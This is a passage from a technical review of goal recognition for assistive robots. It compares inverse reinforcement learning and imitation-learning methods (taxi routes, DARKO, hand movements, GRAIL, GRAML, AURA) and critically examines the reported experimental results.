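*Inverse linear-quadratic regulation* takes the second approach. It assumes that the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, and that costs are quadratic (they depend on squares and products of the state and action variables). Q and V are then quadratic too, so the program can store each as a few matrices and numbers. It computes them backwards from the end of the movement, with one round of matrix calculations per time step.

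In *Intent Prediction and Trajectory Forecasting via Predictive Inverse Linear-Quadratic Regulation*, Monfort, Liu and Ziebart applied this to hand movements recorded by a depth camera. The state consists of the hand's position, velocity and acceleration in three dimensions, plus a constant. The program learns two cost matrices, one covering velocity and acceleration during the movement and one penalising ending far from the target. The first leaves out position, so it can describe how people reach independently of where the cup stood in the recordings. The program matches averages of squares and products, such as the average squared speed, rather than simple totals such as the number of dark corridors.

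For each target, the resulting policy is a bell curve centred on the most likely movement. Suppose the cup stands behind the pill box, so the hand should move faster if it is reaching for the cup. The most likely movement in the next time step is 10 cm for the cup and 4 cm for the pill box, with a standard deviation of 3 cm for both. If the hand moves 8 cm, the likelihood is almost twice as high for the cup, and with equal priors the probability that the cup is the target is 66%.

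The calculation requires the duration of the whole movement, which an observer can't know in advance. Monfort and colleagues estimate the remaining time for each possible target by dividing the distance left by the average distance covered per step in that type of movement. They also learn a separate cost function for each of nine types of movement, such as reaching, pouring and drinking. Their posterior is therefore a joint distribution over the target, the type of movement and its duration.

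Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey used linear-quadratic costs to learn controllers from five deliberately imperfect demonstrations of a simulated helicopter hovering. A margin-based method learned a poor controller because no cost function had an optimal flight whose features matched those of the demonstrations. The controller based on causal entropy flew at least as well as the demonstrations, judged by the original costs. This supports the claim that the entropy approach tolerates mistakes in the demonstrations, although the experiment tested control, not goal inference.

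Quadratic costs make the method fast, but they also make the policy a bell curve. A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't describe a hand that goes either left or right around a vase. If the demonstrations contain both routes equally often, the most likely movement under the model is between them, straight into the vase. For the same reason, the observer would still need a model with separate paths for the lit and dark corridors.

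## Experiments on goal prediction with inverse reinforcement learning

### Taxi drivers, 2008

Ziebart and colleagues developed maximum entropy IRL to model taxi drivers. GPS devices recorded 25 drivers in and around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, over more than 100,000 miles. The recordings didn't include destinations, so a program started a new trip wherever a cab had stood still for long enough. After discarding trips that were too short, too noisy or too circular, the researchers had roughly 9,000. Some of the destinations they treated as correct are probably wrong, because the program could also have split a trip at a long red light.

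In the main test, each method was given the start and destination of a trip and predicted the route. The route predicted by maximum entropy IRL matched at least 90% of the real one on 53% of the test trips, compared with 50% for a Boltzmann model and 43% for the route with the shortest estimated travel time. Goal inference depends more on the probability a model assigns to the driver's actual route than on its best guess. The average log loss per route was 6.85 nats for maximum entropy IRL and 7.91 for the Boltzmann model, so the recorded routes were typically almost three times as probable under IRL.

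To predict destinations, Ziebart and colleagues took trips that ended at one of five places, estimated the prior over destinations from the training trips and applied Bayes' rule. They plotted accuracy against the fraction of the route observed but included no baseline, so the plot doesn't show how much observing the route improved predictions over the prior alone. In their example, a cab is driving west, which makes the three eastern destinations improbable. The relative probabilities of the two western destinations come mainly from the prior.

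Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, tested the method against stronger baselines. They cite a study of 102 drivers in which only 35% of trips followed the route that a commercial planner estimated to be fastest, which is a good reason to learn drivers' preferences instead of assuming them. They also added features for the time of day, the day of the week and traffic reports, so that the penalty for using a motorway could rise in the rush hour.

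One task was to predict 55,725 turns at junctions when the destination was known. A uniform guess among the available turns was right 46.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for IRL. But a Markov model that only counted where drivers had gone after the same stretch of road was right 86.2% of the time. The log loss was 0.78 nats for the uniform guess, 0.32 for the Markov model and 0.20 for IRL, so the Markov model achieved about four fifths of IRL's improvement over the uniform guess.

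For unknown destinations, the main comparison was with Predestination, a program by John Krumm and Eric Horvitz. It divides the map into squares and assumes that drivers take fairly efficient routes, which makes it a simple kind of rational planner. Ziebart and colleagues built their own version of it and gave it the same prior as their IRL model. The table shows the average distance in kilometres between the predicted and true destinations on 1,881 test trips. For each competing method, it uses the version that did best at each point.

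| Share of the trip observed | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model | 9.31 | 8.50 | 7.91 | 7.58 | 6.94 | 6.40 |
| Predestination | 7.74 | 7.26 | 5.17 | 4.46 | 3.95 | 3.69 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 6.70 | 5.81 | 5.01 | 4.70 | 3.98 | 3.32 |

Learning the costs reduced the error by more than a kilometre early in the trip, when a prediction is most useful. By 60% of the trip, Predestination was slightly better.

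The IRL figures come from averaging the locations of all possible destinations, weighted by their probability. When the program instead chose the single most probable destination after 10% of the trip, its average error was 11.18 km, the worst of any method at that point. An average location can be fairly close to several likely destinations without being anywhere the driver would go. That may be good enough for a traffic warning, but not for a helper that has to choose between bringing the kettle and bringing the pill box.

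Taxi drivers are also a hard test of destination prediction, because they visit far more destinations than other drivers. Ziebart and colleagues expected ordinary drivers' destinations to be much easier to predict, and their routes somewhat harder.

### DARKO, 2016

The taxi program had a complete road map and learned from all its training trips before predicting anything. Rhinehart and Kitani's program, DARKO, starts with no map, no list of goals and no demonstrations. It learns from a camera on the person's hat, using software that tracks the camera's position and recognises when the person picks up or puts down an object. Whenever the person stops moving, DARKO adds the place to its list of goals, treats everything since the last stop as a demonstration and adjusts its reward weights. It then starts predicting where the person will go next.

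The state contains the person's position, the objects they are holding and the type of room where they last stopped. The reward has a feature for each of these, and others for picking up or putting down each object. In one example, DARKO assigned the bedroom and the kitchen about equal probability until the person picked up a mug, after which it assigned the kitchen a higher probability.

Rhinehart and Kitani recorded people in two homes, two offices and a laboratory, with three or four long recordings in each place and about 200 activities in all. Each recording represented a day, but the participants followed scripts they had helped write, with steps such as getting a snack and a plate in the kitchen and eating at the dining table. Activities took 21 seconds on average. The scripts probably make the connection between objects and goals more regular than in ordinary life, where people also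 carry mugs into the bedroom, for example.

The table shows the mean probability each method assigned to the true goal, a measure that favours overconfident methods. Every method used the same position tracking and discovered goals, and learned from the same recordings as they came in. Logistic regression used only the current state, the max-margin method used a short history, and the recurrent neural network used the whole sequence so far.

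| Method | Home 1 | Home 2 | Office 1 | Office 2 | Lab | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARKO | 0.524 | 0.378 | 0.667 | 0.392 | 0.473 | 0.487 |
| Logistic regression | 0.458 | 0.297 | 0.569 | 0.323 | 0.348 | 0.399 |
| Max-margin | 0.403 | 0.299 | 0.600 | 0.382 | 0.297 | 0.396 |
| Recurrent network | 0.291 | 0.274 | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.455 | 0.346 |
| Uniform posterior | 0.181 | 0.098 | 0.233 | 0.111 | 0.113 | 0.147 |

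DARKO had the highest score in every scene, although its lead over the max-margin method in the second office was only 0.01. On average, it gave the true goal more than three times as much probability as the uniform posterior did. Logistic regression, which has no model of planning, achieved about three quarters of that gain.

Mistakes by the vision software cost DARKO more than any choice of prediction method. When people labelled the goals and objects by hand, its average score rose from 0.49 to 0.76. Rhinehart and Kitani used these hand labels to test which features mattered:

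| Features in the reward | Home 1 | Home 2 | Office 1 | Office 2 | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and actions | 0.851 | 0.683 | 0.700 | 0.666 | 0.880 |
| State only | 0.735 | 0.574 | 0.581 | 0.549 | 0.892 |
| Position only | 0.674 | 0.597 | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.886 |

In the lab, the state features alone did slightly better than the full set. Rhinehart and Kitani attribute this to the simple routine there, in which the state and the previous stop almost determined the next goal. In the homes and offices, the full set was best, but adding the held objects and the previous room without the actions lowered the score in three of the four places. Position alone gave an average of 0.68, so most of the gain over a uniform posterior came from knowing where the person was.

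Treating every stop as a goal is crude, since people also stop to tie their shoelaces. The stop detector was 62% to 73% accurate. An alternative detector, which added a goal whenever a program was confident about the type of room, led to worse predictions in all five places. Its predictions were worse even in the first home, where it was 93% accurate at finding goals and the stop detector was 62% accurate. DARKO also can't predict a person's first visit to a place, because the place isn't on its list until they stop there.

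Rhinehart and Kitani proved that DARKO's average loss approaches that of the best fixed reward weights chosen in hindsight. The proof uses the log loss on the person's actions, so the guarantee doesn't extend to goal prediction.

DARKO can also estimate how many steps remain, which would help an observer who doesn't know what fraction of the task is complete. In the lab, the median error was 6% of the true length, compared with 35% for a method that looked up the most similar earlier trip. In the two homes, the errors were 30% and 35%, slightly worse than the lookup method.

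### Hand movements, 2015 and 2019

In 2015, Monfort and colleagues tested their model of hand movements on CAD-120, a set of 120 depth-camera recordings of activities such as making cereal and taking medicine. They compared its log loss with that of predictions based on the nearest target, on the two preceding activities, and on both together. The IRL model did better than these predictions, and it did best when it used the combined prediction as its prior.

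The program identified activities more accurately when it was given the start and end of each movement. With this information, it identified the current activity in 81% of 63 test movements after seeing the first fifth. When it had to find the boundaries itself, as a helper in a real kitchen must, it was right in 67%.

In 2019, Gaurav and Ziebart used the same model but fitted it differently. Monfort and colleagues had chosen the weights that made the recorded movements most probable, but such weights can be a compromise that blurs the differences between goals.

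The corridors from the previous section can illustrate this. The person took the dark corridor on 12% of trips to room A, and that corridor is the only way to room B. Suppose there is another pair of corridors, one lit and one dark, and either can be used to reach both rooms. There the person chooses the dark one half the time, perhaps because they know it well, whichever room they are going to, so this choice gives no evidence about the goal. If the recordings contain equally many choices at both places and the model has a single weight for darkness, the best fit is 31% dark at both. When the person then enters the dark corridor that leads to B, the model gives B a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.31) = 76%, instead of the 89% it would give using the correct rate of 12%.

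Gaurav and Ziebart avoid this by fitting the weights to the goals. For each candidate goal g, the feature difference described in the previous section is

D(g) = features so far + expected features of the rest of the way to g − expected features of a whole path to g

The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is

D(true goal) − the sum of P(g | path so far) × D(g) over all candidate goals

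At the second pair of corridors, D is the same for A and B, so the terms cancel and those choices don't affect the weights. At the first pair, suppose the darkness weight fits the 12% and the person enters the dark corridor on a trip to B. For the darkness feature, D is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 for A and 1 − 1 = 0 for B, and the probability of A is 0.11. The gradient is 0 − 0.11 × 0.88, or about −0.09. The program therefore slightly increases the penalty for darkness, which makes A a less likely explanation for the choice. Trips to A through the dark corridor push the weight the other way, and the two effects balance at 12%.

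The new objective is not concave, so it can have several peaks. Gaurav and Ziebart started the optimization from zero weights, random weights and the weights fitted to whole movements. They ended with very similar weights each time, so the extra peaks apparently did little harm on their data.

#### The pointing task

For their first experiment, Gaurav and Ziebart used recordings of 18 people steering a robot's arm towards hanging balls by moving their own arms in front of a depth camera. Each person made 60 movements, 1,080 in all. The program chose among five balls, so a uniform guess would be right 20% of the time.

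| Share of the path observed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest goal | 21.4% | 28.6% | 58.6% | 100% |
| IRL fitted to trajectories | 28.6% | 28.6% | 64.3% | 100% |
| IRL fitted to goals | 28.6% | 35.7% | 92.8% | 100% |

Fitting to goals made no difference to accuracy after 20% of the path but made a very large difference after 60%. The pattern was similar for log loss, where the old method needed 70% of the path to reach the level that the new method reached at 50%. Gaurav and Ziebart also report 57.9% accuracy for logistic regression after 60 time steps, about 55% of an average movement.

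The accuracies suggest that the test set was much smaller than 1,080 movements. Every figure in the table except 58.6% is a multiple of 1/14, which would be unlikely with a large test set. The paper doesn't give the number of test cases behind the table. If there were 14, the two ways of fitting were right in 13 and 9 cases at 60%. If they disagreed in only four cases and were equally good, all four would favour the same method one time in eight, so the evidence that one is better would be weak.

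The 58.6% accuracy reported for the nearest-goal rule at 60% may be a misprint for 78.6%, which is 11/14. The rule's macro recall there is 39.3%, half of 78.6%, and in all the other pointing results with accuracy below 100%, macro recall is about half the accuracy. If 78.6% is correct, guessing the nearest ball did better than IRL fitted to trajectories, and the new method beat the nearest-goal rule by two cases out of 14.

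#### Everyday activities

On CAD-120, after 60% of the movement, the model fitted to goals had an accuracy of 90.1%, compared with 84.1% for the one fitted to trajectories. But its macro recall was lower, at 87.5% compared with 94.2%. If both models were tested on the same movements, the model fitted to goals did better on common activities and worse on rarer ones. That could make it a worse choice for a helper if the rarer activities matter most.

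The two models may have been tested on different movements, though, which could account for part of the six-point gain. The older model's accuracies are identical to those Monfort and colleagues published in 2015. They correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 63, but the new model's accuracies below 100% don't. The two papers also divide the activities differently, since Monfort and colleagues merged each "moving" step with the step after it.

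### Uniform and stronger baselines

Only two of these experiments include a uniform baseline, and only DARKO's applies it to goals.

| Experiment | Uniform baseline | Strongest other baseline | IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi turns, destination known (accuracy) | 46.4% | 86.2%, Markov model | 93.2% |
| Taxi destinations, 20% observed (error) | None | 7.26 km, Predestination | 5.81 km |
| DARKO (average probability of the true goal) | 0.147 | 0.399, logistic regression | 0.487 |
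| Pointing, 60% observed (accuracy) | None | 64.3%, IRL fitted to trajectories | 92.8% |
| CAD-120, 60% observed (accuracy) | None | 84.1%, IRL fitted to trajectories | 90.1% |

In both experiments with a uniform baseline, a simple learned method achieved most of IRL's improvement over uniform guessing. A researcher who reported only that improvement would credit IRL with gains that counting or logistic regression can also achieve. None of the experiments tested the goal-serving model, so they don't show how much IRL improves on it.

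### Work since 2019

Much of the later research uses IRL to predict paths. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied it to a road network with 200 million states, more than 600 times as many as in the Pittsburgh network. Given the destination, IRL predicted the driver's exact route on 50% of trips, compared with 43% for a hand-designed cost function.

In a smaller test on selected cities, the 2008 method with a simple linear reward exactly matched 45.2% of driving routes. A more flexible reward, partly a neural network, raised this to 50.1%, and a new algorithm added only 0.2 points. Such scores can't stand in for goal inference, because Bayes' rule depends on a method's probabilities. Another reward raised the share of exact matches from 45.2% to 49.2%, but its probabilities were much worse, with log loss rising from 4.4 to 26.7.

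Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, review what this research has established about travel. They note that a platform had selected the routes in the Google study, so they may not reflect what drivers in general prefer. They also describe a 2023 study of Shanghai taxis in which a learned reward predicted routes to destinations absent from the training data. This supports adding new candidate goals without new recordings, at least within one city. There is much less evidence that a reward transfers to another road network or still holds after a real change to the roads.

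Other recent work forecasts movement over short distances. *GoIRL* (2025) uses maximum entropy IRL to predict vehicle paths from lane maps, and *Unified Pedestrian Path Prediction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts a pedestrian's next 12 steps from the previous eight. Neither task requires a probability for each of several named goals.

*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) infers goals and compares two versions of the same approach, a network that takes the whole observed path as input and a simplified one with fewer parameters. The simplified network did better in every environment tested, and its posterior narrowed towards the true goal as it received more of the demonstration. The comparison doesn't include a uniform posterior, so it doesn't measure the gain over one.

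Some researchers now fit only a few parameters to demonstrations. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), a Boltzmann model predicts which target a person is steering a cursor towards. Its cost function penalises moving in the wrong direction and moving by the wrong amount. The researchers fitted beta and the weights of the two penalties to 1,968 labelled movements. On 194 other movements, the model predicted the correct target 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path and 91.2% after half. The weights serve the same purpose as a learned reward, although the paper doesn't call this IRL.

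Other methods learn without an explicit reward for each goal. Elhadad and colleagues learn a separate policy for each goal, and *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains neural networks on the paths of many agents. Its best model predicted the right goal 13.9% of the time after a tenth of the path and 58.5% after nine tenths. It did about as well on agents absent from the training data, at 11.7% and 60.4%.

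Researchers have begun to use general vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to infer goals from body-worn cameras. In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested how well several of these models infer what the wearer of a device such as smart glasses wants help with. According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), the best model chose the right goal from a list 84% of the time, compared with 93% for people. When the models had to come up with the goal themselves, they produced a relevant one 55% of the time. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the difficulty lies in drawing up the list of candidate goals, which DARKO did by waiting for the person to stop.

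## Learning a separate policy for each goal by imitation

An observer has to turn a learned reward back into a policy before using it to infer goals. Imitation learning can skip the reward and learn the policy directly from demonstrations. Elhadad and colleagues built a goal recogniser this way, called GRAIL (Goal Recognition Alignment through Imitation Learning). It learns how the agent behaves when pursuing each goal, including its habits and mistakes.

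### From demonstrations to a best guess

GRAIL works as follows:

1. Sort the demonstrations by goal.
2. Train a separate policy on the demonstrations of each goal.
3. When a new sequence begins, give each observed state to every policy and compare the action it predicts with the action the agent took.
4. Return the goal whose policy has the smallest average error.

Demonstrations of the same goal can start and end in different places, and they can contain detours. The first two steps happen in advance. The last two take less than a second on an ordinary computer because they need only one calculation per policy and no planner or simulator.

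The error is the *mean squared error*, the average squared difference between the predicted and observed actions. In the earlier example, the hand moves 8 cm, and the predictions are 10 cm for the cup and 4 cm for the pill box. The squared errors are 4 and 16, so GRAIL would return the cup.

This score ranks the goals but doesn't give their probabilities. If real movements scatter around each prediction in a bell curve of the same width, and the priors are equal, the goal with the smallest error is also the most probable. But its probability depends on the width, which GRAIL doesn't estimate. In the example, the probability of the cup was 66% with a standard deviation of 3 cm, but would be more than 99% with 1 cm.

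Because the score is an average, it also doesn't reflect the amount of evidence. Ten movements with these same errors get the same score as one. With a standard deviation of 3 cm, however, ten would raise the probability that the goal is the cup from 66% to 99.9%. A robot that should act only above a certain probability therefore can't use the score directly. Elhadad and colleagues suggest calibrated scores as future work.

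Squared error can also make a goal seem less likely when people pursue it in several ways. Like the bell curve of the quadratic-cost model, a network trained to predict the average movement can't represent two ways of reaching around a vase, so every real reach would match its prediction poorly.

### Three ways to copy behaviour

Elhadad and colleagues tried three learning methods in step 2. The simplest, *behavioural cloning*, trains a neural network to give a high probability to the action recorded in each state. If the person opened the cupboard first on 12 of 20 medicine visits, a well-fitted network gives that action a probability of about 60% in the starting state, as counting would. Unlike a table of counts, the network also makes predictions for states missing from the recordings, based on similar recorded states.

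When a robot acts on a cloned policy, small errors can take it into unfamiliar states, where it makes larger errors. *Beyond Mimicry* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues, 2026) describes these compounding errors and memorisation as the two main failures of simple imitation. Compounding matters less in goal inference because the policy only predicts actions. After a wrong prediction, the observed person's own action determines the next state, and the policy predicts again from there. But its predictions are still unreliable in states that no demonstration covers.

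*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) trains two networks against each other. The policy acts in a simulator, and a classifier learns to distinguish its actions from the demonstrated ones. The policy earns a reward when the classifier labels its actions as demonstrated. As training alternates between the two networks, the policy learns to match how often the demonstrator visits each state and what it does there.

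*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL) uses the same contest but builds a reward function into the classifier. For an action a in state s, the classifier estimates the probability that it came from a demonstration as

exp(r(s, a)) / (exp(r(s, a)) + P(a | s))

where r is the learned reward and P(a | s) is the probability under the current policy. AIRL therefore produces both a reward and a policy, but GRAIL uses only the policy to infer goals.

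Behavioural cloning learns from the recordings alone, while GAIL and AIRL also need a simulator. In the grid experiments, training took about 5 seconds per goal for cloning, 60 for GAIL and 240 for AIRL.

### An agent with preferred routes

The first experiment resembles the example of the walker who likes to reach the grocery store through the park. An agent starts on the western side of a 9 by 9 grid, facing east. One goal is in the northeast corner and the other is in the southeast corner, with several equally short routes to each. Elhadad and colleagues programmed the agent to go north first when heading for the northeast goal and east first when heading for the southeast one. They recorded ten sequences per goal, seven for training and three for testing.

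GRAIL had an F1 score of 1.0 with all three learners when between 20% and 40% of each sequence was visible. The comparison method, GRAQL, which learns from rewards how to reach each goal, scored between 0.3 and 0.5, no better than chance.

This task is very easy for a method with access to the demonstrations. Every trip to the northeast goal starts with a turn north, and every trip to the southeast goal starts with a step east, so counting the first actions would also give a score of 1.0. The experiment shows that demonstrations are valuable when an agent has strong habits, but it doesn't show that a neural network gets more out of them than counting would.

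GRAQL also did worse than a rational model would. Turning north starts a shortest route to the northeast goal but wastes time on the way to the southeast one, so a good planner would recognise the northeast goal immediately. Only starting east fits both goals equally well, and a planner that guessed at random in those cases would have an F1 score of about 0.73.

Elhadad and colleagues attribute GRAQL's failure to the shared eastward start, but that accounts for only half of the trips. Their maps of GRAQL's training suggest a second cause. GRAQL mostly took eastward routes to both goals during training, so it probably had poor estimates of how useful the northward route was. More thorough training might have closed part of the gap without any demonstrations.

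### Wasted turns

In the second experiment, the agent followed a shortest path but made needless turns on the spot. The table shows the average F1 scores, with the best in each row in bold.

| Goals | Observed | GRAQL | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | **0.83** | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 20% | **0.90** | **0.90** | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.93 | **1.00** | 0.87 | 0.84 |
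| 4 | 10% | 0.46 | **0.59** | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.73 | **0.75** | 0.72 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.81 | **1.00** | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | **0.47** | 0.45 |
| 6 | 20% | 0.51 | 0.63 | **0.71** | 0.68 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.57 | **0.84** | 0.79 | 0.77 |

GRAIL's advantage was clearest with six goals. When the observer saw 10% of the sequence, GRAIL's three versions scored between 0.42 and 0.47, compared with 0.31 for GRAQL. At 30%, behavioural cloning scored 0.84 and GRAQL 0.57. But with two goals, GRAQL did better than GAIL and AIRL at every observed fraction. The paper describes behavioural cloning as leading in most conditions, although it led alone in only four of the nine and tied for first in one.

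### Efficient movement

The results were quite different when the agent took a shortest path without wasted turns:

| Goals | Observed | GRAQL | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | **0.80** | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 20% | **0.93** | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 30% | **1.00** | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 10% | **0.72** | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 20% | **0.90** | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
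| 4 | 30% | **0.97** | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | **0.58** | 0.53 |
| 6 | 20% | 0.81 | 0.71 | **0.85** | 0.81 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | **0.92** | 0.89 |

GRAQL scored higher than behavioural cloning in all nine conditions. This is expected, because GRAQL assumes that the agent is efficient, which was now true. GRAQL had also trained in the simulator for a long time, while the cloned policies had only seven recordings per goal. GAIL learned from the same recordings but could also train in the simulator, and it scored slightly higher than GRAQL with six goals.

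### How much the grid scores can tell us

The tests were very small. With two goals, a recogniser that always returns the same one has an F1 score of 1/3. In three of the six two-goal conditions, the mean and standard deviation for cloning are exactly what ten runs would give if each scored either 1 or 1/3. Runs would score this way if the test sequences for each goal were nearly identical, which is plausible because every sequence starts from the same square. If this pattern holds with efficient movement and 10% observed, GRAQL had seven perfect runs and cloning had six, so the difference between their mean scores of 0.80 and 0.73 would come from a single run.

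The scores for GAIL and AIRL seem to be calculated differently from those for cloning and GRAQL. When there are two goals, the agent moves efficiently and 30% of the sequence is observed, GAIL has a mean score of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A single mistake among the six test sequences would lower a run's score by 0.17, so ten runs averaging 0.96 couldn't have so small a standard deviation. Comparing GAIL with AIRL, or cloning with GRAQL, is therefore safer than comparing across these pairs.

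### Reaching with a robot arm

Elhadad and colleagues also tested GRAIL on a simulated robot arm that reaches for one of four targets. They used 150 sequences per goal for training and 50 for testing, and showed the recogniser only the first 2% of each. Shamir and colleagues report that a reach takes about 20 steps on average in a benchmark with the same kind of arm, so GRAIL's recogniser probably saw a single action.

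The researchers compared GRAIL with DRACO, which trains neural networks by reward. When they added random noise to the arm's actions, behavioural cloning had the highest F1 score at every noise level, beating DRACO by up to about 0.4. Without noise, it is unclear how much better GRAIL did, if at all. According to the paper's introduction, GRAIL was equal to or slightly worse than DRACO, but in the results section all three versions of GRAIL were ahead. The individual scores appear only in a chart.

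Even without noise, GRAIL had an advantage because it learned from recordings of the same program it was tested on. DRACO learned to reach by practising with a different algorithm, so it may have learned different movements that worked just as well. In the grid, too, only GRAIL was trained on the agent's preferred routes and wasted turns. The gains therefore measure the combined value of the demonstrations and the algorithm.

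For a household robot, this can still be a fair comparison if recordings of the person are available, since the method is meant to use them. But all the habits and mistakes in these experiments were artificial. People's habits are less regular than those of a program that always turns north, and seven recordings may not be enough to learn them.

### Is the reward necessary?

GAIL and AIRL both use adversarial training, but only AIRL learns a reward. GAIL scored higher in all 18 grid conditions, by 0.03 on average, and trained in a quarter of the time. The researchers cut the same sequences at three different points, so these results are weaker evidence than 18 independent wins. Still, they give no sign that learning a reward improves goal inference when the environment stays the same.

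The classifier formula helps explain why. Once the policy behaves like the demonstrator, the classifier can't do better than 50%, so exp(r) has to equal P(a | s). The reward is then the logarithm of the policy's probabilities and adds no information about how the agent behaves in that room.

A reward could still be useful if the room changes, since the usual argument for learning one is that it transfers better than a policy. A reward that merely repeats the old policy wouldn't transfer, because it would still favour the old route after someone moved the kettle. To transfer, the reward AIRL learns usually has to depend on states, such as whether the kettle is full, and not on particular actions. Elhadad and colleagues kept the layout fixed, so their experiments don't test whether rewards transfer.

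Because GRAIL learns a separate policy for each goal, it also cannot apply what it learns about one goal to another, as a method with shared reward weights can. If a person dislikes dark corridors, GRAIL has to learn this separately for each destination.

Gavenski and colleagues, who include one of GRAIL's developers, argue that imitation learning research has pursued the wrong objective. They want programs to learn reusable skills, such as grasping and placing, and the rules for combining them. In their view, current methods mostly memorise demonstrations and perform much worse when the context changes. They cite GRAIL to show how accurately such methods can reproduce demonstrated behaviour.

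Gavenski and colleagues propose measuring the *generalisation boundary*, which is how different a new situation can be before the success rate falls below a chosen threshold. They measure this difference by counting changes, such as replacing a blue block with a yellow one. A researcher could test a goal recogniser similarly by changing the cup, then moving the kettle, then adding a step to the recipe. The paper is a research proposal and reports no experiments.

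### Goals added after training

If the person in the kitchen starts making cocoa, GRAIL needs recordings of cocoa-making and a new policy before it can recognise that goal. GRAQL and DRACO also have to train again, though in a simulator. *ODGR* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a separate problem, called *online dynamic goal recognition*. It divides the work into learning about the environment, adapting to a new set of goals and inferring the goal from behaviour. Its proof of concept, in a simple grid world, uses transfer learning, which reuses what a program has already learned about other goals.

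Another solution is to learn to judge whether two sequences have the same goal. *GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) gives the example of a service robot that recognises which recipe a person is making and then finds a new recipe in the book. The paper's program first trains agents to pursue practice goals and records pairs of sequences. It then trains a neural network to turn each sequence into a list of numbers, so that two lists are similar if their sequences have the same goal and dissimilar otherwise. The similarity of two lists is exp(−d), where d is the sum of the absolute differences between their corresponding entries.

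To add cocoa-making as a goal, the program needs only one or more example sequences of it. The program compares the observed sequence with the examples for every candidate goal and returns the goal whose examples are most similar on average. A person can supply the examples, or a planner can generate them. A variant called GC-GRAML generates its own examples with a *goal-conditioned policy*, a single policy that takes the goal as an input and so can pursue many goals.

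In grid worlds, GRAML was slightly less accurate than GRAQL. It scored 35% to GRAQL's 40% after 30% of the sequence, and 82% to GRAQL's 90% after all of it. But it could adapt to new goals much faster. In a simulated car park with five candidate spaces, GC-GRAML needed about 36 seconds to adapt, while DRACO needed ten hours. GRAML's test was also stricter than GRAIL's in one respect, because in the continuous environments the examples came from a different policy than the behaviour to be recognised. The program therefore couldn't succeed just by learning one agent's habits.

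A goal-conditioned policy can also infer goals directly. Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky (2026), in *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning*, train one such policy on rewards in a simulator. To score a new goal, their program GC-AURA gives the policy that goal as input and compares the policy's actions with the observed ones. With the robot arm, training GC-AURA took about 1,400 rounds, compared with 400 rounds per goal for DRACO, so GC-AURA needs less training when there are four or more goals. It reached a perfect F1 score with 10% of the sequence visible, even though the observed actions were noisy.

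A second program, Meta-AURA, is also designed for changes to the environment. It trains on many layouts to find a policy that it can adjust quickly to a new layout. In an unfamiliar maze with 1% of the sequence visible, it had an F1 score of 0.90 after 500 rounds of adjustment, compared with 0.40 for DRACO after 1,000 rounds of training from scratch.

In the benchmark of Shamir and colleagues, these methods work better in some settings than in others. The table gives their accuracy on newly introduced goals after the first 30% of a sequence. BG-GRAML is the version of GRAML that receives example sequences.

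| Method | What it needs for a new goal | Robot arm | Car park | Four-room maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRACO | Training a new policy | 90% | 100% | 56% |
| BG-GRAML | Example sequences | 79% | 93% | 75% |
| GC-GRAML | The goal; it generates the examples | 82% | 54% | 68% |
| GC-AURA | The goal | 87% | 53% | 22% |

In the maze, GC-AURA's accuracy stayed at 22% even when it was given the whole sequence. This is close to guessing, since the benchmark averages about five candidate goals per problem. GC-GRAML also relies on a goal-conditioned policy but identified the goal in 97% of the complete sequences. The problem may therefore be how GC-AURA compares the policy's actions with the observed ones, rather than its use of a single policy for many goals.

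GC-GRAML and GC-AURA can recognise a new goal without anyone demonstrating it, but they assume the person will pursue it roughly as the simulated agent does. BG-GRAML can use an example from the person, such as a recording of them making cocoa, which might include a few of their habits. But one recording isn't enough to tell which steps they repeat every time and which they happened to take that day.

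## The data and domain knowledge required, and what demonstrations cannot settle

A planner needs a description of the kitchen but no recordings of the person, while imitation learning needs recordings but little description of the kitchen. The table lists what each method needs to infer goals.

| Method | Goal list | Action model | Features | Demonstrations | Goal labels | Access to the environment |
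|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over goal-serving actions | Yes | Steps that serve each goal | No | No | No | No |
| Rational planner | Yes | Effects and costs of actions | No | No | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning per goal | Yes | List of actions only | No | No | No | Yes, for training |
| Maximum entropy IRL | Yes | Effects of actions | Yes | Yes | Yes, often just the end point | No, if the effects are known |
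| Behavioural cloning | Yes | List of actions only | No | Yes, for each goal | Yes | No |
| Adversarial imitation | Yes | List of actions only | No | Yes, for each goal | Yes | Yes, for training |
| Direct classifier | Yes | No | Facts about the state, or past actions | Yes, for each goal | Yes | No |

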